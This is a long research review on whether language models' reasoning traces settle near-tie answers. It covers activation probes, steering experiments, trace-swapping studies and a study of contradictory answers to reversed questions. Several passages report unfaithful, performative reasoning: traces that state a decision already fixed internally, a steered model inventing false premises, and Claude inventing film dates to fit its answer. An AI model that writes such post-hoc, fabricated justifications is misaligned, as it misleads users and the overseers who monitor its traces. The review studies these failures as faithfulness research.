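Comparing questions of equal difficulty could remedy this, but the study's measure of empirical difficulty doesn't allow it. On a yes/no question, empirical difficulty is the log-odds of the wrong answer. Its absolute value is the margin, so questions of equal difficulty also have equal margins. With five options, normalised entropy can vary even when difficulty is fixed. If the correct answer and the best wrong answer tie for most likely, entropy can range from 0.43, when two options each have half the probability, to 1, when all five have equal shares.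 But that only allows a comparison of two-way ties with five-way ties, not of ties with settled answers. Controlling for difficulty requires a measure that doesn't depend on the model's first answer, such as the number of steps in a calculation or how often people get the question right.

Trace length is also related to question difficulty. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used probes to predict during the reasoning whether the final answer would be correct. The probes scored worse late in the traces, largely because only the harder questions had traces that long. In Wan's study, uncertain questions also produced longer traces, so longer reasoning there may reflect difficulty as much as a weak first answer.

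Greater difficulty doesn't always make answers less stable. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested models with increasing amounts of reasoning on problems at several levels of difficulty. Changes from right to wrong began to outnumber changes from wrong to right after about 2,000 tokens on the easiest problems and 8,000 on the hardest. This is partly because a model that is nearly always right has few wrong answers left to correct. But in about two-thirds of 80 right-to-wrong changes that the researchers read, the model explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. Long reasoning can evidently overturn correct answers on easy problems, but the paper compared problems by difficulty, not by how close the model started to a tie.

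### What grouping does to the correlations

Wan and colleagues divide the range of entropy into more than a hundred bands, average each feature within a band, and compute the correlation across the averages. This keeps the many low-entropy questions from dominating, but it also makes relationships look stronger. If entropy had a correlation of 0.2 with some feature across single questions, averaging in groups of twelve would raise it to about 0.58. The grouped correlations are therefore better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size on any one question.

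A second weakness is the use of entropy to measure uncertainty. CommonsenseQA has five options and SocialIQA has three, so a question with high entropy may still have a clear leader. PIQA and StrategyQA avoid this problem because they have only two options, but the researchers did not include them when they studied the traces and ran the swap test.

The models are also small, and none of them were trained, as later reasoning models are, to write long traces and revise them. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that studying a single round of reasoning leaves out such revisions.

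### Flips from changing the order of the options

Any test that sorts questions by the gap between the two leading options also needs a baseline, because unsure answers change for trivial reasons. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) changed the order of the options in multiple-choice questions. For a given model and task, the answers that flipped were mostly those where the two leading options had started close together. In the median combination of model and task, a randomly chosen question that flipped had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen question that didn't about 85% of the time. The gap explanation predicts this difference between near ties and settled answers.

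*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) found the same trend in models that pick one option from a list. Shuffling the list changed over a third of answers when the model's certainty was below 0.8, about 17% when it was between 0.9 and 0.999, and 7% when it was 0.999 or higher.

This certainty differs from the probability that the model gave its chosen option when it read the list, which barely varied, from 93% to 99.5%, even though the share of answers that changed fell from over a third to 7%. A probability read from one ordering can therefore greatly overstate how settled the answer is. If a study takes its margins from a single ordering, it will count some unsettled questions as settled, and reasoning will seem to overturn strong first answers more often than it does. Averaging over several orderings would give a better estimate of where the model starts, and how often the answer changes between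 orderings would show how much change to expect without any new reasoning.

### Reasoning that strengthens the first lean

Other studies support the idea that traces tend to favour the model's starting position, without sorting questions by margin. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, rely on a property of Bayesian updating: if a belief already takes account of everything known, nobody can predict from it which way it will move next. They fit the line

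change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × initial belief

across many questions, and call β₁ the Martingale Score. At a score of 0.2, a question that starts 20 points higher than another ends on average 24 points higher. The researchers found positive scores across models and prompts on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about academic papers. Higher scores also went with less accurate forecasts.

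This fits biased writing, since the reasoning tends to push the belief further in the direction of the initial lean. Random error in measuring the initial belief can't easily explain this, because it would make beliefs appear to move back towards the middle. But a second language model scored the beliefs from the first model's output, and the initial belief came from the beginning of that output, not from a forced answer. If models use cautious wording at the start and firm wording at the end, the scores would be positive even if the underlying probabilities hadn't changed.

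Option probabilities avoid that problem. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, compared direct answers with reasoned ones for seven models on MMLU, which has over 15,000 questions in 57 subjects. All seven gave their chosen option a higher probability after reasoning. When the answer stayed the same, confidence also matched accuracy less well after reasoning in every model. In one example, the question asked which option was not a symptom of anaphylaxis. The model's reasoning wrongly treated the correct option as a symptom, but the model still chose it, with about ten points more confidence than before.

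So a trace can raise confidence in an answer without supporting it, and it can have an effect even when the answer stays the same. Fu and colleagues also found that confidence rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. This may be because wrong answers usually start with lower probabilities, which leaves more room for the same push to raise them, even if reasoning doesn't favour wrong answers.

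Reasoning models may be less prone to this one-sidedness. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise a belief when new evidence goes against it, and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B. Several other models often identified the evidence as weakening a conclusion but still answered that the conclusion held. They may have discounted the evidence, or it may have lowered their confidence in the conclusion, but not enough to change the answer.

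A trace that starts from a firm answer may also be of lower quality. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 100 traces on Countdown, a number puzzle. Flaws appeared in 37.3% of the traces where confidence didn't rise steadily with the reasoning and in 11.8% of those where it did, though the second group had only 17 traces, two of them flawed. In the first group, confidence could have been high from the start or could have gone up and down, so some of those traces may have begun near a tie.

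### Using the margin to decide when to reason

The closest test on recent reasoning models is in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025). GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen3 models answered each question directly, then answered again with reasoning if their confidence was below a threshold. One of the four measures of confidence was the margin, which is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. The study used seven datasets covering common sense, general knowledge, mathematics, science and law.

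For GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy was 54.1% without reasoning and 79.9% with it. When the model reasoned only on the 68% of questions with the smallest margins, accuracy was 79.1%. Reasoning on the same number of questions chosen at random would have given about 72%. These figures imply that reasoning added about 37 points on the questions with small margins and only about 2.5 points on the rest. The second gain is small partly because the researchers set the threshold to lose no more than about one point overall. Still, the margin could be used to pick out a group of questions, nearly a third of the total, on which reasoning hardly improved accuracy.

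The margin didn't work as well for the other two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which had to reason on every question to stay within one point of full accuracy. Qwen3-32B's margins fell in a narrow range, so they were of little use for sorting questions. With a different measure, the probability it gave to its direct answer being true, Qwen3-32B could skip reasoning on about a quarter of questions.

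The GPT-OSS figures combine all seven datasets, so even this result isn't quite a comparison of near ties with settled answers. One dataset, GSM8K, has very low accuracy without reasoning. If its questions also tend to have small margins, the threshold partly separates mathematics from common sense. Results within single datasets reduce this worry. On MMLU, StrategyQA and a set of story puzzles, both GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B kept their full accuracy with 30–50% fewer tokens, given a suitable measure of confidence.

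The study also measures accuracy rather than how often answers change, so corrections and new errors can cancel out. A model that starts unsure may also keep its first answer. When one model was asked where to put a glass after drinking from it, it chose the dishwasher and gave that answer a 59% chance of being true. It chose the dishwasher again after reasoning.

No published study appears to have sorted questions by the margin of a reasoning model's first answer and counted how often the model's own trace changes that answer. Kumaran and colleagues related initial confidence to changes of mind question by question, but their model read outside advice, not its own reasoning. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* comes close, because it recorded the first and final answers and the entropy before reasoning. On StrategyQA, the instruction-tuned models' average entropy was 0.23 with a standard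 deviation of 0.35, so it varied enough between questions to sort them. The published comparisons use averages for tasks and kinds of model, but the same data could be used to test individual questions this way.

### Uncertainty that reasoning does not resolve

*When Should LLMs Reason?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a limit to how far initial uncertainty predicts a benefit from reasoning, so near ties may not simply be the questions where reasoning matters most. The study measured next-token entropy over the first 64 tokens of seven models' responses under an ordinary prompt. Entropy tended to fall over this stretch on tasks where reasoning helped most, and more often rose or fluctuated where reasoning helped little or did harm. When total entropy was very high, reasoning was unlikely to converge reliably.

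Their routing rule therefore has the model answer directly, without longer reasoning, when entropy rises and its total is high. For several models, the threshold was a total of 32, or an average of 0.5 per token, equivalent to about 1.6 equally likely next tokens. Across 15 benchmarks, the method used 16–55% fewer tokens at comparable accuracy. But next-token entropy includes uncertainty about wording. A model can give "First" and "To begin" similar probabilities while strongly favoring one answer, so a high total doesn't necessarily mean a near tie between answers. The clearest pattern also comes from comparing tasks.

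Reasoning can also end in a firm answer without resolving what made the model unsure. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a factual question that GPT-OSS-20B declined to answer after reasoning briefly and considering a few possibilities. With more reasoning, it gave a confident wrong answer. In such traces, the model recalled or even made up information that supported its initial belief.

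On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the wrong final answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. The same number of tokens is a smaller share of a longer trace, so the model may not have settled on the answer sooner at high effort. If the model is near a tie because it lacks the fact it needs, reasoning would easily change its answer, since more text gives it more chances to write something that favours one answer. Such a change would be little evidence of which answer was right.

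## Answers readable inside the model before the reasoning begins

Forcing a model to answer early can change its answer, because doing so adds a prompt the model would not otherwise have seen. A probe avoids this problem by reading the model's activations at the last token before the reasoning, without asking for an answer.

Changing those activations can also help test whether a strong lean itself leads a model to write a trace that supports it, which sorting by confidence did not settle. If researchers change the lean but not the question, and the trace changes, then the lean can affect what the model writes.

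### Building a probe from average activations

At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, five models answered 500 training questions per task with reasoning. The researchers recorded the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. They then averaged the activations separately for questions on which the model went on to answer yes and no, and subtracted one average from the other:

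w = average activations before "yes" − average activations before "no"

This gives a direction in activation space. To predict the model's answer to a new question, the researchers measured how closely the model's activations pointed in that direction. They shuffled the options and labelled answers by meaning, so a preference for the letter A or B can't explain the results.

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen question that ended in yes has a higher score than a randomly chosen one that ended in no. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation of the two groups gives 1.

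| Task | AUC, range over five models | Average AUC | Average accuracy gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 0.996 | 1.2 |
| Social Chemistry | 0.993–0.998 | 0.996 | −0.2 |
| Sports Understanding | 0.808–0.961 | 0.910 | 9.4 |
| Logical Deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0.748 | 9.7 |

The probes predicted the answer almost perfectly on the two tasks where reasoning hardly improved accuracy, and least well on Logical Deduction, where reasoning helped most. The researchers suggest that on Logical Deduction the models work out the answer while they reason. This evidence compares tasks and doesn't separate near ties from settled answers. The relationship is also inconsistent. Reasoning helped almost as much on Sports Understanding, where the answers were much easier to predict. Within Logical Deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24 points) and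 had the highest probe AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest.

One possible reason is that the activations before the reasoning are the same for every trace the model might write, so no probe can predict every final answer when traces for the same question reach different ones. Suppose that on half the questions 75% of traces end in yes, and on the other half 25% do. A probe that perfectly distinguished the two groups of questions would still have an AUC of only 0.75. The average for Logical Deduction could therefore mean that the probes were bad at detecting which answer the model leaned toward, or that they detected it well but the traces often disagreed. Gemma 2 2B got only 62% of these questions right even with reasoning, so its traces may well have disagreed often.

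### Steering the answer

To test whether the direction affects the answer, the researchers added a multiple of w to the activations at every token the model generated. They used questions the model had answered correctly and pushed the activations towards the wrong answer.

Any large disturbance could make a model reason so badly that it guesses, which would flip about half of its yes/no answers. As a control, the researchers added random vectors of the same length, at right angles to w. The flip rate for these generally levelled off near 50%. Steering along w flipped more answers than the random vectors did in every combination of model and task. The difference was clearest in the larger models, mainly because the random vectors affected them less.

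In the abstract of an earlier version of *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso reported that steering flipped answers in over 50% of cases. That figure isn't impressive by itself, since guessing would produce nearly as many flips. In the current abstract, they instead report that steering "often" flips answers, at rates well above the control in most combinations.

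The pushes were also large. Subtracting w once would move the average "yes" activations to the average "no" activations. The experiment used pushes from two to twenty times that size, although many runs stopped before reaching the strongest push because the output no longer contained a readable answer. The experiment shows that this direction can control the answer, but the much smaller differences that occur naturally may have less effect.

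The traces that led to the flipped answers often had one of two flaws. In some, the model invented a premise. For example, the steered model supported a wrong answer about Lionel Messi by writing that he is a basketball player. In others, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. One model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

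The researchers had GPT-5-mini sort the flipped traces, then re-sort a random sample of 200. In the first sorting of that sample, 47 traces had a false premise and a conclusion that followed from it, 40 had true premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 had both flaws. It labelled the other five sound, presumably by mistake, since every final answer was wrong. The two sortings agreed on 81.5% of the sample. Traces with both flaws became more common as the steering got stronger, so some of the flips probably came from damage to the model's reasoning.

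The invented premises are good evidence that a lean can shape the trace, as the biased-writing explanation requires. The question about Messi stayed the same, and pushing the model towards one answer made it write a false claim supporting that answer. But the push continued while the model wrote, so the experiment doesn't show that a lean present only at the start would have the same effect.

The researchers read the second flaw as a sign that the answer can change by a route other than the trace. But they also steered the tokens of the final answer, so the steering may have changed the answer directly. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the model starts its answer.

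They had little success with GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model they tried. Its AUC exceeded 0.9 only on Anachronisms, and even on that task steering flipped hardly more answers than random directions. The researchers suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write. The steering method may also have been unsuitable. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) cautions that a direction that a linear probe can read may not be the best one for steering. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues left GPT-OSS 20B out of their steering experiments because it sends each token through only some parts of its network, which they thought required a different technique.

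### Following two large reasoning models

Boppana and colleagues studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared three ways of predicting the final answer from a partial reasoning trace. The first used a probe on the model's activations. The second forced the model to answer at that point and measured the probabilities of the four option letters. The third used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a monitor that read only the text and either named the option the model seemed to favour or made no prediction.

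On MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning of the trace. The monitor started well behind and caught up later. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually. The researchers compared how steeply accuracy rose for each method:

| Model and questions | Slope gap, probe and monitor | Slope gap, forced answers and monitor |
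|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A large gap means that the activations contained the answer from early on, while it appeared only gradually in the text. The researchers call such reasoning performative. A gap near zero means that the answer became readable in the text and in the activations at about the same rate. The two sets of questions differ very clearly for R1 but less so for GPT-OSS, whose gap on GPQA-Diamond was still about half as large as on MMLU-Redux.

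This comparison is between easy and hard tasks, and R1 started with some lean even on the hard one, GPQA-Diamond. At the beginning of those traces, the probe, the forced answer, or both matched the final answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 44% expected from two independent random guesses among four options.

The researchers also compared traces within MMLU-Redux. In 215 of 522 R1 traces, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% from start to finish. These traces averaged 0.020 written changes of course, such as "Wait" or "Let me reconsider", per step, compared with 0.045 in the other traces. For GPT-OSS, the rate was 0.053 in the 124 of 514 traces that met the same threshold and 0.096 in the rest.

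This comes closer to comparing settled answers with unsettled ones, but it sorted traces by their probe readings from start to finish. If a trace started at 95% and its reasoning then gave serious weight to another option, the probe would probably have dropped below 90%, putting the trace in the other group. The confident group would therefore contain fewer changes of course even if the starting point made no difference. Sorting by the first probe reading alone would avoid this. The other group also wasn't made up of near ties, since it included every trace that started at, say, 85%.

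According to the published abstract, changes of course occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's prediction. That seems too strong, because R1 still wrote them at nearly half the usual rate in traces where the probe's confidence stayed above 90%. On a question about the term "New World Order", R1 went through all four options three times while the probe kept predicting the same one with high confidence.

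The lean could also change late in a trace. On a question about Python syntax, the probe reached 90% for an answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38, R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the trace and the probe switched to another answer. So some answers that appear settled do change for a reason given in the text.

The researchers then tested whether these written changes came just before or just after shifts of at least 20% in the probe's leading answer. R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a shift on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, the written changes seemed to come first. There was no consistent order, and the results depended heavily on the number of steps and the size of shift the researchers chose.

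### Sub-answers that appear during the reasoning

Arithmetic studies find less of the answer in the activations before reasoning begins. In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". The model writes that B is 5, substitutes it into the first equation and gets 6. The researchers trained separate probes at every token and layer to read the values of A and B.

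They first concluded that models solve single-step parts, such as the value of B, before they start to reason. In the final version of the study, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, concluded that models calculate these values during the reasoning too. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B show how much the results changed:

| Value to read | Best probe accuracy before reasoning, earlier version | Final version |
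|---|---|---|
| B, which takes one step | 99.7% | 50.5% |
| A, which takes two steps | 54.7% | 17.9% |
| C, a value in another problem type that isn't needed for the answer | 99.1% | 43.7% |

In the final version, no arithmetic expression appeared in both the training and the test questions. Otherwise, a probe could learn that activations containing "2 + 3" go with the label 5, even if the model had not added the numbers. Preventing this probably explains much of the drop. It also reversed the earlier conclusion that the model calculated every value in advance, including C. The final version suggests that the model doesn't calculate values it won't need.

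Before the reasoning began, the probes decoded B with 29% to 67% accuracy across nine models, so the activations may have held part of the result. Accuracy on A was 17.8% in five of the nine models, which may be what a probe gets by always choosing the most common digit. Once the reasoning began, the probes decoded A and B with 97–100% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B.

These results are consistent with the high AUC on Anachronisms. A model may detect that an iPhone doesn't belong in the Second World War without writing anything, but it needs several steps to add the numbers. Kudo and colleagues point out that the earlier probes had similar difficulty with Logical Deduction, which also requires several steps. They did not measure a margin on any question, so their results are about the type of task rather than closeness to a tie.

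### What a weakly readable answer shows about near ties

A probe can fail to predict the final answer for at least three reasons, so its failure doesn't show that the model starts near a tie.

The model may not lean toward any answer before it reasons. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B invented puzzles with several possible answers. The model solved 98.7% of them with written reasoning. Before the reasoning, their probe identified the final answer 17.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. Even if the model had no lean here, this would be a tie among many answers that is resolved by calculation, as in the multiplication example, rather than a close call between two plausible answers.

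The model's lean toward an answer may instead be in a form that the probe can't detect. On R1's long traces, simple linear probes had an accuracy of 31.9% on MMLU-Redux, compared with 88.0% for pooled probes. The probes in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* read only one token and one direction, so they may have missed information elsewhere.

The probe may also be poor. When Boppana and colleagues trained their better type of probe on the same activations with a learning rate a hundred times lower, its accuracy fell from 88.0% to 25.5%, about chance on four options.

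Forcing the model to answer at the same point can help tell these cases apart. If its forced answers are confident and usually match its final ones, the probe has missed a lean. On Logical Deduction, the five models got 62–78% of answers right without reasoning, where guessing would get about half right. They must have leaned toward an answer on many questions, though accuracy alone doesn't show how strongly.

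A model's final answer can be readable before the reasoning begins even if the model starts near a tie. Suppose a model starts at 55% yes on half the questions and 45% on the rest, and its reasoning always ends on the side it started on. A probe that predicts the final answer could then have an AUC of 1, because AUC depends on the order of the scores and not on the distance between them.

A probe can also do well by detecting a feature of the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a probe that detects hard questions and so predicts whether answers will be correct. In the anachronism task, the tokens most associated with the probe direction included "impossible", so the probe may be detecting a general concept that implies the answer. The researchers accept this interpretation but still call such a concept a pre-committed answer.

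Probes in the middle of a trace may also read the option the model is about to mention rather than its final answer. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate in its puzzles, Han and colleagues could read that candidate from the activations 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time. They found the opposite in Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, using a probe that read the whole trace so far, which is closer to the method used on R1. The concern therefore applies less clearly to the R1 results, and it hardly applies to probes that read activations before the reasoning starts.

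A model can also seem committed by luck. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) defines the commitment point as the first point in the trace where a forced answer is correct, and treats everything after it as performative. On a yes/no question that starts at an exact tie, the first forced answer would be correct half the time by chance. The paper does distinguish this measure from whether the written steps caused the answer.

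None of these studies examined near ties directly. To do so, researchers could sort questions from one task by how close the probe's score is to the boundary between yes and no, then count how often repeated traces disagree.

### How a lean can act through the trace

An early lean toward one answer can affect the final answer by changing what the model writes. Kudo and colleagues tested this in an earlier version of their paper with activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with those from another problem. In one example, the original problem contained B = 2 + 4 and the other B = 2 + 3, so the correct values of A were 7 and 6, respectively.

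When the researchers patched the activations and let the model write its own reasoning, the answer changed to that of the other problem in all 2,000 test cases, but it never changed when they made the model use the original reasoning. The patched activations therefore affected the answer only through the written reasoning. Given the later probing results, they probably carried the changed number rather than a finished sum. Even so, the experiment shows that information can be present before the reasoning begins and still affect the answer only through that reasoning.

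The river questions show how this could work for a lean. Suppose the final log-odds depend only on the trace, and the trace depends on the first answer:

final log-odds = push from the trace

push from the trace = 2 × first log-odds + random variation

The average push is 5.88 on the Thames question and 0.40 on the Ural question. If the random variation has a standard deviation of 1.5, fewer than one trace in 10,000 ends in no on the Thames question, compared with about 39% on the Ural question. A researcher could predict the Thames answer almost perfectly before the reasoning begins, even though the model takes its final answer entirely from the trace.

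If someone deleted the trace, the model might still give its first answer, yes, to the Thames question, but if someone inserted a trace with a push of −1.5, it would answer no. The removal and contrary-trace tests showed this pattern on the anachronism task, where the answer was also readable in advance. The trace in this example is a cause of the answer, since changing it changes the answer, but it isn't an independent cause, because the first lean largely determines the trace's content.

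Esakkiraja and colleagues found signs of an early decision in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, that had to choose whether to use an external tool. Linear probes applied before the first reasoning token predicted the choice with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. Steering at the highest strength flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether it pushed toward or away from using the tool. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true/false task flipped none.

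The traces often justified the new decision. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", it normally explained that its only tool was for changing the volume. After steering, it reasoned that the user might want the volume tool and set the volume to 100.

Steering Qwen3-4B also worked better when the model reasoned first:

| Benchmark and push | Decisions flipped with reasoning | Decisions flipped without reasoning |
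|---|---|---|
| When2Call, towards using a tool | 62% | 29% |
| When2Call, away from using a tool | 49% | 18% |
| BFCL, towards using a tool | 53% | 27% |
| BFCL, away from using a tool | 26% | 20% |

The reasoning increased the number of flips, which it should not have done if it only described a decision that was already fixed. It may have strengthened the effect of the steering, with each sentence in favour of the tool making the next one more likely. However, the researchers steered throughout the response, so longer responses also gave the steering more tokens to act on. Steering only before the reasoning would separate these two explanations.

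If leans work this way, the trace should affect the answer more when the model starts near a tie. On the Thames question, nearly all traces would support yes because the model already leaned that way, so ten agreeing traces would not be independent evidence for it. On the Ural question, the lean is too weak to determine what the model writes, so the answer would depend much more on which imperfectly recalled river length happens to appear in the trace.

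## Close calls on questions without an agreed answer

Which of the Danube and the Ural is longer is a matter of fact, so a model that starts near a tie can answer correctly if it recalls their lengths correctly. Most exam questions are like this. On these questions, a near tie usually means that the model lacks a fact or hasn't done a calculation, and reasoning can sometimes supply it.

Suppose a model has to say whether "a man is holding a guitar on a stage" implies that the man is performing. People would disagree, and there may be no further fact or calculation that would settle it. Both answers are plausible, which isn't true of some ties caused by ignorance. If the model starts at 55% yes and ends at 98% after reasoning, the reasoning has resolved the near tie, but it is hard to say what information it added.

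Reasoning is also harder to judge when a question has no agreed answer. On an exam, useful reasoning should correct more answers than it makes wrong. For these questions, researchers need other checks, such as whether the model's probabilities match how people's answers split, or whether its answers stay consistent when they reverse the question.

### Swapping traces on questions that divide people

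In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) used about 4,600 questions from ChaosNLI, a dataset with labels from 100 people for each item. Its creators chose items on which earlier labellers had disagreed with each other or models had disagreed with the majority label. In two of its three parts, MNLI and SNLI, the task is to judge whether a statement is true, false or undetermined given a short text. In the third, αNLI, the task is to choose which of two hypotheses better explains how a story gets from its beginning to its end.

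Seven open reasoning models wrote traces for these questions. The researchers gave each model's traces to all seven models, making 49 combinations of writer and reader, and measured the reader's option probabilities after the trace. For each combination and dataset, they averaged three scores: accuracy, which still treats a single label as correct; the distance between the reader's probabilities and the shares of people who chose each option; and how well the reader's ranking of the options matched the human ranking.

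They separated the contributions of writer and reader with an analysis of variance, which fits the formula

score = overall average + effect of the reader + effect of the trace's writer + remainder

The trace's contribution is the share of variation in the 49 scores that comes from differences between writers. The prior's contribution is the share that comes from differences between readers, where a model's prior is what it tends to favour as a reader, whichever trace it gets.

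| Dataset | Trace's share of accuracy, 90% of the trace | Trace's share of accuracy, full trace | Reader's share of the ranking score | Reader's share of the distance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 65.2% | 99.5% | 71.1% | 83.3% |
| SNLI | 43.9% | 98.6% | 81.7% | 67.7% |
| αNLI | 83.5% | 99.4% | 0.1% | 76.9% |

The last two columns are for the full trace. Chen and colleagues' abstract puts the trace's share of accuracy at 99% and the prior's share of the ranking at over 80%. The 99% holds on all three datasets, but the prior's share of the ranking exceeds 80% only on SNLI. On αNLI it is close to zero, because with two options the winner determines the whole ranking. With three options, a trace can determine the winner without determining which option comes second, and second place seems to depend mostly on the reader.

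The accuracy result is good evidence that a complete trace has a large causal influence. The models' accuracy on MNLI ranged from 43.7% to 73.4% before any reasoning, and was nearly identical after they read the same writer's traces. But 99% of the variation can still be a small amount. On αNLI, the models' accuracy with their own traces ranged only from 86.0% to 89.0%.

Much of the influence also came at the very end of the trace. On SNLI, the trace's share more than doubled over the last tenth of the text. Chen and colleagues point out that the traces usually end with an explicit verdict, such as "A must be the correct choice". The readers may simply have adopted that verdict, as Garcia's models often adopted the answer line of a worked solution.

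The experiment shows that a full trace determines the answer, but not that it does so more often when the options are close. The analysis used average scores for whole datasets and didn't sort questions by margin. Disagreement between people also doesn't imply a near tie in the model, which may be 95% sure of an answer that only half of the labellers chose. The researchers recorded each model's option probabilities before any reasoning, so they could sort the questions by the initial margin of the model reading the trace and count how often that model adopted a trace's answer that differed from its own first answer.

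The distance score needs more caution because the researchers converted logits to probabilities by dividing each option's logit by the sum of the logits, without exponentiating first. Logits of 20, 18 and 15 would normally become 88%, 12% and 1%, but this method gives 38%, 34% and 28%. Adding 10 to every logit would leave the normal probabilities unchanged but change these to 36%, 34% and 30%. A model's usual level of logits therefore affects its distance score whatever the trace contains, and the analysis includes that effect in the prior. The ranking score doesn't have this problem.

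When the models used their own traces, reasoning brought their probabilities closer to the split among human labels in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset. On MNLI, it also lowered accuracy in five of the seven models. A trace can evidently bring a model's probabilities closer to the human split on average while making the model pick the accepted label less often.

### The same question in reverse

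A comparison between two obscure things has a correct answer, but a model that doesn't know the relevant facts can't work it out by thinking longer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models such questions in both directions, such as whether one book is longer than another and then whether the second is longer than the first. A model contradicts itself if it answers yes to both or no to both.

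They tested 4,834 pairs of questions about dates, lengths, ages, areas and locations. Each model answered each question ten times, with reasoning. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that type of question leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 percentage points overall.
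- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the lengths of two novels, *The Great Hunt* and *House of Leaves*. Some prompts asked whether *The Great Hunt* is longer, and others asked whether *House of Leaves* is longer. The model put *House of Leaves* at about 700 pages for both questions. Each trace looks reasonable when read alone, but the estimates for *The Great Hunt* differed between the questions. They were over 800 pages in seven of ten traces for the first question and about 600 pages in all ten for the second.

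The rates varied widely between models:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (pretrained only) | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
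| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 thinking tokens | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04% |

These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the rates say little about current ones.

A simple sum shows why contradictions should be more common on close calls. Let k be the log-odds that the model's knowledge gives to X being bigger than Y, and let b be a bias towards saying yes:

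log-odds of yes to "Is X bigger than Y?" = k + b

log-odds of yes to "Is Y bigger than X?" = −k + b

The model is more likely to answer yes than no in both directions whenever the bias b is larger than the absolute value of k. Suppose b is 1.2. On the Danube and the Ural, where k is 0.20, the model would answer yes 80% of the time in one direction and 73% in the other. Its accuracy would be 80% and 27%, a large enough difference to count. On the Danube and the Thames, where k is 2.94, it would answer yes 98% and 15% of the time, so its answers would be consistent.

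The published rates don't test this prediction, because Arcuschin and colleagues report them by model and not by how close the two values were. They also kept the gap between the values to 5–25% of the property's full range, which excludes very close and very distant pairs. Even the size of that gap wouldn't establish how close the model was to a tie. A model that knows neither release date can be near a tie on two films released decades apart, and the researchers deliberately chose things that few people have heard of.

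Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking, compared the release dates of the Indian films *Taal* and *Puratchikkaaran*. In one set of 25 responses, it always said that *Taal* came out later. In another set of 25, it said 23 times that *Puratchikkaaran* did. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999 and dated the other film before or after that to fit its answer. In this case, the researchers also checked what the model knew by asking only for the date of *Puratchikkaaran*. Without extended thinking, the model said it didn't know, and with extended thinking it gave dates from 1987 to 2013.

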